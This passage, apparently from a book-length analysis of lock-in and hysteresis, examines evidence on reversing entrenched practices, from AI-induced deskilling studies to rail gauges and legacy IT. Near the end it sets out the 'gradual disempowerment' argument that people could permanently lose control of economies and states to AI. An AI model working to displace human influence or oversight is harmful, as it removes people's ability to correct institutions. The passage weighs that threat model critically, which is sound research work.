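Now suppose there was no discount and A really is worth 10 points at the start. If nobody has bought A yet, subsidising B's early buyers until B is worth as much as A takes 63 points in total. After 50 insurers have bought A, A is worth 15 points, so B's first buyer needs a subsidy of 11. The subsidy then falls by 0.3 points with each buyer, and paying it to the 37 buyers who need it takes about 207 points.

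| Earlier buyers of A | Subsidy for first buyer of B | Buyers who need a subsidy | Total subsidy | Future buyers at which A and B give equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 63 | 61 |
| 50 | 11 | 37 | about 207 | 111 |
| 100 | 16 | 54 | about 435 | 161 |

The total rises steeply because a wider gap requires larger payments to more buyers. If the first buyer of B needs a subsidy of G, the total is about G²/0.6 + G/2, so doubling G nearly quadruples the total.

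The last column helps readers judge whether the change is still worth making. After 100 sales of A, B is better for future buyers only if there will be more than 161 of them, compared with 61 at the start. With only 120 more buyers, they do better by staying with A, although all buyers, past and future, would have done better overall if the market had chosen B at the start. B is as good as before, but by Liebowitz and Margolis's test, a loss that people could once have remedied is no longer worth remedying.

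These figures assume that everyone who already has A keeps it, that newcomers all choose B once the subsidy begins, and that A's vendor neither improves the product nor cuts its price, so A's value to newcomers stays the same. If the vendor cut its price by the equivalent of 2 points after 50 sales, the total subsidy would rise from 207 to about 288. Moving the existing users as well would cost still more. But if A's extra value came from its current users, and ten of the 50 stopped using it, the subsidy would fall to about 172. Someone who can wait for old systems to wear out may therefore pay less.

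### Losing the means to return

The calculation also assumes that B stays worth 4 while nobody uses it, but an abandoned method may get worse. If B's last supplier closed and its starting value fell from 4 to 1, the subsidy needed after 50 sales of A would rise from 207 to about 334.

At the insurer, people used to read every application without a ranking, which took three weeks, compared with four days with the software. Going back would take nearly four times as much staff time, and if the company has cut its hiring team to match the software, it has no spare recruiters to do the work. The firm that used to train its interviewers may have dropped the course. Somebody may have thrown away the old interview guides and the records of how well people hired that way had performed. The recruiters who were best at the old method, and had most to gain from its return, may have left. The managers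 who would have to approve the change may owe their promotions to the scores.

The company can buy back some of these things faster than others. It can hire more staff within months, but they need someone to teach them. Suppose 100 recruiters know how to judge an unranked application, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and the company trains their replacements only to use the scores. About 11 of the original recruiters remain after ten years, and one after twenty. If each skilled recruiter can train three others a year, 11 can rebuild a group of 100 within two years, while one would need four years. Once the last skilled recruiter leaves, the company has to work out the method again from whatever records it kept.

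Training can also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. In 12 of the 13 reports in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues for practical coding help, such as how to write a particular command or which ready-made code to use, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. Juniors may well get better answers to simple questions from AI, and seniors save time. But a senior who answers a simple question may also explain something the junior didn't know to ask about, and the interviews can't show how much of that juniors now miss.

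### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Records can't always replace people, because some knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully put it into words. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether people could lose the ability to build even a technology as well known as the atomic bomb. They interviewed weapons designers and examined how the technology had spread between countries.

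Nuclear weapon designers relied on judgement as well as equations and computer programs. The programs simplified what happens in an explosion, and designers learned from tests and older colleagues when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. People who wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing instead of just following instructions.

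The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years after the war to test its own. This is imperfect evidence about tacit knowledge, because much of the work went into producing plutonium. Anyone rebuilding a bomb would also know that it could work, unlike the original inventors.

The United States later had a smaller problem of this kind. The US Government Accountability Office (2009) reported in *Nuclear Weapons* that the agency responsible for American warheads no longer knew how to make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. It eventually made the material again, after delays and extra spending. Most office work is easier to relearn, so these cases show how knowledge can disappear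 when nobody practises it, but not how often this happens.

### Colonoscopy without AI

Many people worry that AI will weaken skills in the same way, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, whether the software was on depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

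Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The two centres that started with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which may simply be because their rates in the first period were high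 by chance.

Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain the low rates both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened from using it. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

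*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such skill loss only in this study. The study did not test for hysteresis, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. Researchers would have to take the software away to find out whether the doctors' performance would recover.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

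| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That would fit both studies, but the Norwegian trial cannot rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had at least another year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

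Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training improved trainees' later colonoscopies, although the study evaluated only six doctors.

### Programmers who never learn the old way

An old method can also disappear because newcomers don't learn it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant, which could write complete solutions if asked. All knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and then took a quiz on it without AI.

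The programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points out of 27 lower than those who had worked without it. Shen and Tamkin call this 17 per cent, although 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and one that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. It was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the programmers without AI had met more errors and had to fix them. The group with AI was not significantly faster.

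Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood that code averaged 86 per cent. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have scored well anyway.

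The experiment measured how much people learned about something new, so it does not show that they lost a skill they already had. The quiz covered concepts they had used only minutes before, according to a summary from Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Nobody retested them a month later or checked whether those who had used AI could catch up with a few hours of practice.

People may find it hard to go back to working without AI, even when told to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter warnings, and the researchers had to recruit from another platform and check screen recordings. A company that wanted its programmers to practise without AI might have similar trouble, especially if it also measured how fast they worked.

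A later experiment found a similar gap in understanding, though it was not an exact replication. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students who used the agent did better on this first task but understood their code less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

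All the students then had to add features to their own game with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but they had started with more complete games. When the researchers adjusted for this, the advantage reversed. Both groups had some kind of AI, and the test used the students' own code rather than a new library, so the two experiments support each other only loosely. The students who had used the agent still preferred it, even though they reported understanding less.

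### How skill loss could create two stable states

Experiments this short cannot show what happens when a whole population uses AI for years. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model in which each person chooses whether to work alone or with AI. Working alone raises a person's unaided skill towards 1, and using AI lowers it towards a minimum, which is 0 in the main examples. People copy those who seem to be doing better, and occasionally switch at random.

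In those examples, a person who works alone gets a payoff equal to their skill, *s*. A person who uses AI gets *b* − *cx*, where *b* is the basic benefit of AI, *x* is the share of people using it, and *c* measures how much its users lose by producing similar work. Each new user lowers average skill, which makes working alone less attractive, but also makes AI output less distinctive, which makes using AI less attractive.

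Suppose *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.25, as in one of the paper's examples. If nobody uses AI, everyone has a skill of 1, so working alone yields 1 and using AI yields only 0.6. If everybody uses AI for long enough, skill falls to 0, so working alone yields nothing and using AI yields 0.35. In both cases, nobody has a reason to switch. If everyone's skill has settled at the average for the current level of AI use, AI becomes the better choice once about 53 per cent of people use it.

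The model produces hysteresis when *b* changes slowly. With a small amount of random switching, most people work alone until *b* rises to about 0.93, and then nearly everyone moves to AI. If *b* falls again, they return to working alone only when it has dropped to about 0.33, because they have lost the skill that made working alone worthwhile.

This version treats everybody who works alone as having average skill. In reality, someone who has kept practising is more skilled than that and has less reason to adopt AI. When Frigerio and colleagues gave each person a separate skill level, and let skills change about as fast as people changed methods, the range narrowed, with people moving to AI at about 0.96 and returning at about 0.79. The range disappears if people keep to one method for long enough relative to the time skills take to change, but the population then divides into highly skilled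 people and people who depend on AI.

In this model, more varied AI output makes widespread adoption harder to reverse. Varied output reduces *c*, the penalty for producing work like everybody else's. When few people use AI, there is hardly any penalty to reduce, so the point at which people adopt AI barely moves. When nearly everyone uses it, the penalty is the main thing pushing them back to working alone. Reducing *c* from 0.25 to 0.10 moves the point of adoption only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the point of return from 0.79 to 0.65. Frigerio and colleagues do not conclude that AI output should be less varied, since variety may have benefits that the calculation holds fixed.

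The results depend heavily on how much skill people lose. A minimum skill of 0 means that long-term AI users eventually cannot do any of the work alone. With *c* at 0.25 and skills changing about as fast as methods, Frigerio and colleagues' formula gives only one stable state if AI users keep at least 47 per cent of full skill. If doctors did lose little or no skill, as the Norwegian trial reported, the model would not predict this kind of lock-in for polyp detection. The model also assumes that AI's quality stays constant. If AI kept improving, people might keep using it because it was better, even if they had lost no skill.

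Frigerio and colleagues assume that people can always recover their skills by working alone, so going back is difficult in their model but still possible.

### The "irreversibility of automation"

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) presents a result that sounds stronger, the "irreversibility of automation", in which a task stays with AI once AI has taken it over. The paper models a company that gives each task to a person or to AI, whichever costs less after adding the expected cost of risks such as errors and legal trouble. The result follows from assuming that the cost of AI never rises and the cost of human work stays fixed.

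Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer £50 per claim and AI costs £60. When the cost of AI falls to £45, the insurer switches. If AI can never again cost more than £45 and the handler can never cost less than £50, the insurer will never have a reason to switch back. This conclusion is correct, but most of it is already in the assumptions. A vendor might raise its price, or a new law might make errors more expensive. If either change raised the cost of AI to £55, the insurer would switch back to the handler by the same rule. Banerjee and Singh describe every theorem in the paper as conditional on its assumptions and do not claim that automation is inevitable.

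This also differs from hysteresis, in which people stay even after the original advantage has gone. In their result, people stay with AI because the cost advantage that made them adopt it never goes away.

The cost of human work may change too, which could make automation harder to reverse than if that cost stayed at £50 per claim. Suppose the insurer has let its claims handlers go, so human work would cost £80 per claim in the first year, while new staff learn, and £50 after that. If AI now costs £55, switching back would cost an extra £25 per claim in the first year and save £5 per claim in each later year. With the same number of claims every year, the insurer would need five more years to recover the extra cost, even before discounting. The vendor could therefore charge more than a trained handler costs and still keep a customer that planned only three or four years ahead.

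## What attempts at reversal have shown

Famous cases such as the QWERTY keyboard can't show how often people leave an established practice, because they are famous for having lasted. Suppose firms introduce 1,000 practices in the same year and abandon a tenth of the survivors every year after that. About 42 are left after thirty years. A historian who studies old practices will find those 42 and may conclude that firms rarely abandon practices, even though they abandoned the other 958. Better evidence comes from researchers who choose a practice first and then follow it, whether or not it lasts.

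### Blood sugar in intensive care

Very ill patients often have high blood sugar, which nurses can lower with insulin. In 2001, researchers in Leuven, Belgium, reported that surgical intensive-care patients were more likely to survive if staff kept their blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre. According to NEJM Journal Watch, organisations of intensive-care specialists then pushed hospitals to adopt this "tight control" for both surgical and medical patients. The Leuven researchers later failed to repeat their result in their own medical unit. The 2009 NICE-SUGAR trial included 6,104 patients at many hospitals, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*. Within 90 days, 27.5 per cent of the patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9 per cent of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control.

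*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined how American hospitals responded to both trials. It covered 353,464 patients in 113 intensive-care units from 2001 to 2012 and classified each patient by the most extreme blood-sugar reading on the first day. The changes in the table are relative to the existing share, so a rise of 1.7 per cent takes 17.2 per cent of patients to about 17.5 per cent.

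| Blood sugar on first day | Share before the 2001 trial | Change per quarter after the 2001 trial | Change after the 2009 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the tight range | 17.2% | up 1.7% | none |
| Too low (under 70) | 3.0% | up 2.5% | down 22.4% at once, then none |
| Too high (180 or more) | 40.2% | down 0.6% | none |

At that pace, the share of patients in the tight range would have reached 26 to 28 per cent by the spring of 2009. If hospitals had then abandoned tight control as fast as they had adopted it, the share would have fallen by more than a fifth by the end of 2012, but it did not fall at all. Dangerously low readings became less common immediately after the second trial, so staff did react to it. They may have guarded against the most obvious danger but otherwise kept their target.

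The records don't show what the staff intended. 2 Minute Medicine's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence based literature* points out that Niven and colleagues used blood-sugar readings instead of data on insulin. Some patients have readings in the tight range without treatment, as 17 per cent did before the first trial, so the study may have missed some changes in practice.

A hospital might have carried on with tight control because its doctors could not see the harm. In a unit with 400 patients a year, all under tight control, the trial's figures imply about 110 deaths instead of the usual 100. Chance alone commonly moves the yearly total by nine or more in either direction, so the doctors would have seen nothing unusual. Workload is a less likely reason, because stopping would have freed staff. A physician's blog post, the Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic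 Control*, put the extra work at four or five full-time jobs for a hospital with 80 intensive-care beds. It also warns that a mistaken practice can do great harm once it becomes an official measure of quality. A hospital that graded itself on tight control would have seen its grade fall when it stopped.

Hospitals in Australia and New Zealand had much less to reverse. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that their intensive-care units had not adopted tight blood-sugar control before 2009, although recommendations at the time favoured it. After the second trial, they loosened their control only slightly. Their caution turned out well, but if the Leuven result had been right, their patients would have gone without a life-saving treatment for eight years.

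### Management practices in Indian weaving mills

Factories in India dropped practices that helped them, while American hospitals kept one that did harm. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) revisits weaving firms near Mumbai nine years after an experiment changed how they were run. The experiment covered 28 plants at 17 family-owned firms and 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording defects by type. Consultants spent a month at every plant and recommended changes, then stayed another four months at randomly chosen treatment plants to help managers make them.

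The treatment plants went from using 25 per cent of the practices to 60 per cent, then fell to 46 per cent by 2017, losing 40 per cent of their gain. The control plants, which got only the advice, went from 28 to 40 per cent, then fell to 32, losing 66 per cent of theirs. The 2018 working paper suggests that practices may last longer when a plant adopts many that support one another. John Roberts, of Milgrom and Roberts, co-wrote it. There were only six control plants, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

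Some practices lasted much better than others. The table covers plants that were not using the practice in 2008 and took it up later.

| Practice | Plants that adopted it | Plants that later dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording quality defects by type | 20 | 0 |
| Monitoring the age of yarn stock | 11 | 0 |
| Preventive maintenance of machines | 10 | 0 |
| Daily meetings on efficiency | 19 | 3 |
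| Daily meetings on defects | 13 | 7 |
| Displaying operating procedures for quality supervisors | 11 | 10 |
| Displaying written procedures for weaving and related steps | 7 | 7 |

Most of the practices that survived had quickly improved quality and stock levels or kept the looms running. Plants tended to drop wall displays and routines that needed a manager's attention every day. They were also more likely to drop practices that had been rare in all the plants before the experiment.

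Bloom and colleagues asked directors and plant managers why they had dropped practices. At the treatment plants, the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the dropped practices. Across all the plants, firms also dropped practices because directors had less time for the plant or because the firm had decided a practice wasn't worth having. A good routine can therefore disappear simply because the one person who insisted on it has left. Levitt and March expected experienced staff to pass routines on to newcomers, but many of the routines in these plants were probably too new for that.

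More of the changes survived than the researchers and consultants had predicted. Before going back, they forecast that the treatment plants would be using 40 per cent of the practices, but the actual figure was 46 per cent. They expected 36 per cent at the same firms' other plants, which had received no help, but found 47 per cent, because directors had copied the practices from one plant to another. Treated firms also ended up with more looms per worker. Bloom and colleagues had no direct production figures for 2017, but estimated from the looms per worker that labour productivity was 35 per cent higher than in the control group.

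### Railways that changed gauge

A railway that changes its gauge, the distance between its rails, can't run its trains on neighbouring lines unless they change too, whereas a mill can remove a wall display on its own. The usual gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches goes back to coal lines near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson built his early locomotives. He used almost the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, and other lines copied it so that they could connect with his.

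Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose a gauge of about 7 feet for the Great Western Railway because he thought wider track would allow faster and steadier trains. In 1846 Parliament generally required new passenger lines in Great Britain to use the narrower gauge, which limited the spread of Brunel's gauge but did not abolish it. The Great Western laid a third rail on many routes so that both kinds of train could use them, and converted its last broad-gauge main line in May 1892. The third rail served the same purpose as the insurer's converter program, which let claims and finance change their payment systems at different times.

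Most railways in the American South had a gauge of 5 feet, so at the edge of the region workers had to move freight between trains or change the wheels under the wagons. In February 1886, the southern companies agreed to convert together to 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the northern gauge for trains to run through. They changed about 13,000 miles of track over two days, 31 May and 1 June. Crews had already hammered in spikes at the new position, so they only had to pull the old spikes from one rail, slide the rail three inches inwards and fasten it.

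The southern railways belonged to a cartel that set freight rates for its members, which may have made it easier for them to agree. In *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, Daniel Gross (2020) compared freight traffic before and after the change. A large share of traffic moved from steamships to railways, but total shipments and prices on the routes he studied did not change. He argues that the cartel may have made the conversion possible and also kept the savings from reaching customers. The railways ended their lock-in, but shippers gained much less than the mileage suggests.

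### Sweden changes sides

Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to switch anyway and gave the country four years to prepare. Workers put up new signs and covered them, rebuilt junctions and altered buses so that passengers could get off on the other side. At ten to five in the morning on 3 September 1967, the few vehicles allowed on the road stopped, crossed to the right and waited until five.

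Accidents fell at first after Sweden switched to driving on the right, probably because people drove more carefully, but returned to their earlier level within about two years. The change needed little policing once it had happened, because a driver who kept to the left would have met oncoming traffic. The same coordination effect, also seen on Arthur's island, had kept Swedes driving on the left for generations.

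The southern railways and the Swedish government could each set a single date for everyone to switch. They did most of the work beforehand, while the old system was still running, so the old and new systems interfered with each other for only hours or days. Both moved to a standard that their neighbours had used for decades, so they already knew it worked. An insurer replacing its hiring scores could also set a date and prepare for it, but it would have no large neighbouring network to join.

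Both of these attempts succeeded, so the selection problem applies here too. The United States passed a law in 1975 to encourage the metric system, but made the change voluntary and set no deadline. In 1982 Congress stopped funding the board in charge, and Americans still buy petrol by the gallon. This failure fits the idea that a common date matters. But Americans also had less to gain from changing, because miles and gallons cause them much less trouble than a break of gauge caused a southern railway.

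### How large a minority it takes

Sometimes nobody has the authority to set a date. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a determined minority could overturn a convention without one. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

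The researchers then added people who always typed a different name, whatever anybody else did. In five groups, these people made up less than a quarter of the group, and by the end an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name. In the other five, they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the ordinary participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* quotes Centola as saying that four people changed nothing, while five converted the whole group.

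The threshold can be well below half because some players meet the new name unusually often by chance. Suppose a player uses whichever name she has met more often in her last twelve rounds, which is close to how participants behaved. She will meet the new name in seven or more of those rounds about 0.4 per cent of the time if a fifth of her partners insist on it, and about 1.4 per cent of the time if a quarter do. Each player who switches makes the others more likely to switch. Below the threshold, those who switch go back to the old name before they can win over enough others.

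Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. In their model, it rises if people remember more of the past, and somewhat if they prefer the established convention. In the experiment, participants had no attachment to a made-up name and nothing to retrain or rebuild. The determined minority worked for the researchers, so they had nothing to lose if they failed. If a quarter of all insurers gave up their hiring scores, they would bear the losses themselves, possibly for years, without knowing how close they were to winning over the rest.

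The result applies only where people want to match one another. Each insurer in the advertising example gained from the software whatever the other did, so no minority in a market like theirs is large enough to start a cascade.

### Old computers in the US government

Governments have more authority than a minority of insurers, but they too can take decades to replace a system. *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), from the US government's auditors at GAO, examined 69 old computer systems that federal agencies had put forward as most in need of replacement, and picked out the 11 worst. These were 23 to 60 years old, with an average age of about 41. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. Two Treasury systems depend on COBOL, a language from 1959 that fewer and fewer programmers know, so agencies may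 have to pay extra for people who do. The same loss of skill would make it hard for the insurer to go back to unranked applications.

For the 2025 financial year, the 24 largest agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79 per cent of their IT budgets, on running and maintaining existing systems. GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) put the federal share at about 75 per cent ten years earlier. This share doesn't measure lock-in very well, because it includes the upkeep of modern systems, and agencies don't have to report how much they spend on old ones.

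What happened to the systems on an earlier list is more informative. In 2019, the auditors named ten that most urgently needed replacing or updating. By February 2025, agencies had finished three, which FedScoop (2025) places at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last. The auditors chose hard cases, so other systems may do better, but failure was not a criterion for choosing the ten.

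The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its electronic health records. It abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and delays. The fourth began in 2017 and had reached five medical centres by 2022. In April 2023, the department stopped adding sites because veterans and clinicians said the system did not meet expectations. It added one more site in March 2024 and announced that December that it would resume the rollout at four others. Users at the first five sites were still generally dissatisfied.

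### Moving code with AI

AI may make the technical part of such projects much cheaper. In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described using AI to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program to do the same job in a different language or on a different system. He averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a typical team could write and check by hand. This is one developer's account of his own project, though, and faults in ported code can take months to appear.

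Porting code faster helps most where code is the main obstacle. Rebuilding the forty items that depend on the insurer's Friday payment list would cost £600,000, which the company would need 150 weeks to recover. If AI cut the whole cost by 80 per cent, recovery would take 30 weeks. But if half the money went on retraining staff, agreeing new procedures and running both systems side by side, and AI cut only the other half by 80 per cent, the total would fall to £360,000 and recovery would take 90 weeks.

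Veterans Affairs had trouble of the second kind. Its fourth attempt installed an existing commercial system, and its clinicians still did not find that it met their needs. The Treasury's COBOL programs look like better candidates for AI, because part of the problem is a shortage of people who can read them. A port is safest when thorough tests can show that the new program does what the old one did. Without such tests, somebody first has to find out what a fifty-year-old program does, including any quirks that other systems rely on.

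### Firms that brought people back

A few companies have reversed their use of AI. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls. The staff's union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. In August, the bank admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed, apologised, and offered the staff their jobs back.

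In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

The bank reversed its decision within weeks, while the people who knew the work were still available. Klarna had to recruit, but many people can learn customer service quickly, and neither company had to rebuild a lost method from old records. Two cases can't show how common such reversals are, because a company that regrets replacing its staff usually has no reason to announce it. The bank's reversal became public because of a union dispute.

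### Losing access to a model

A company can also lose an AI model that it wanted to keep. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, the coding tool SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It proposed to end access on 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest its contract provided for.

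Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they handled about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers who wanted those models could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts or gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its models in Cursor.

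The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access beyond the deadline, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained newer ones, and OpenAI got stronger protections over how others could use its models and their output. Because access continued, we can't tell how well Cursor's users would have managed without OpenAI. The episode does show that a supplier can put a customer's access in doubt for three months over a change of ownership that the customer's users had no say in.

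Smaller customers face a more routine version of this, because vendors retire old models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice before withdrawing these models from the service that other companies' software uses. GPT-5 was only sixteen months old at the shutdown date. Any program that still requests it after that date gets an error message, and versions that customers have trained further on their own examples stop working the same day.

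Suppose the insurer uses GPT-5 mini to sort claims, sending it a billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month and getting 100 million back. At the prices TecAdmin lists, this costs $450 a month. OpenAI's recommended replacement would cost $1,500, and a smaller new model $150. If the insurer has kept a few thousand old claims with the correct answers, it can find out in a day or two whether the smaller model is good enough. Without them, it has to pay more than three times as much to be safe, or switch to the smaller model and rely on complaints to find errors.

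## Whether lock-in could become permanent

Most of the lock-ins that historians can study have ended. The southern railways and the Swedish government planned a way out, and other old practices disappeared when a war, a new technology or a new generation made them irrelevant. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could prevent lock-ins from ending in these ways. People might gradually lose influence without anyone intending it, or somebody might deliberately use AI to preserve a particular set of values permanently.

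### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their economies, states and cultures even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Their argument rests on four main premises:

- Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people.
- AI reduces that need.
- Competition rewards each firm or government that replaces people with AI.
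- When people lose influence over one of these systems, they find it harder to correct the others.

If all four hold, all firms and governments could eventually stop needing people. People would then have nothing to bargain with if they wanted their influence back.

Historical evidence suggests that institutions attend more to people's interests when they depend on those people. Pay for work has stayed at about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research linking this need to the spread of public education and political rights. They also cite work on states that rely on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention.

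But votes and established rights can also protect people whom employers don't need, at least while most other people are still working. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, few of whom do paid work. Norway has a stable democracy as well as large oil revenues, although it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

The claim that AI will remove the need for people is mostly a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could do the new jobs too. Human involvement has already fallen slightly in some places. For example, human code review fell at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but the company still employed hundreds of developers.

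The premise about competition follows the same logic as the insurers' case, in which each firm had to buy advertising software once its rival had it. Kulveit and colleagues add a feedback loop that works through workers' training. If students expect AI to do most accounting, fewer of them will study it, and employers who then can't find accountants will have more reason to buy AI. This would be the kind of self-reinforcing mechanism that Sydow and colleagues require for path dependence, but nobody has shown how strong it is.

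Influence has often spread from one system to another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so such influence can delay a correction for a long time without preventing it.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that fixing one system can weaken another. Suppose a government collects £80 billion a year from taxes on wages and £20 billion from taxes on AI companies. A policy that lowers wages by a tenth and raises AI profits by a tenth would cost the government £6 billion a year. If it collected £20 billion from wages and £80 billion from AI companies, the same policy would bring in an extra £6 billion. The government could share this money with people who had lost their jobs, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed the taxes they used to pay.

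People's loss of economic power might be hard to notice, because they could get richer while their share shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities in a wealthy economy.

The final step, from losing influence to losing it permanently, has the least evidence. Even dictators have needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people could refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove this limit, but no state has ever run without human soldiers and officials. Historical evidence can support each mechanism separately, but it cannot show what would happen if all of them operated together.

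### Feedback between language models and their users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested one part of the cultural argument in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Companies train language models on what people write, people learn from the models, and companies train new models on what those people write next. The researchers worry that a user may take a model's answer as independent confirmation when it partly repeats the user's own opinion, and so count the same evidence twice.

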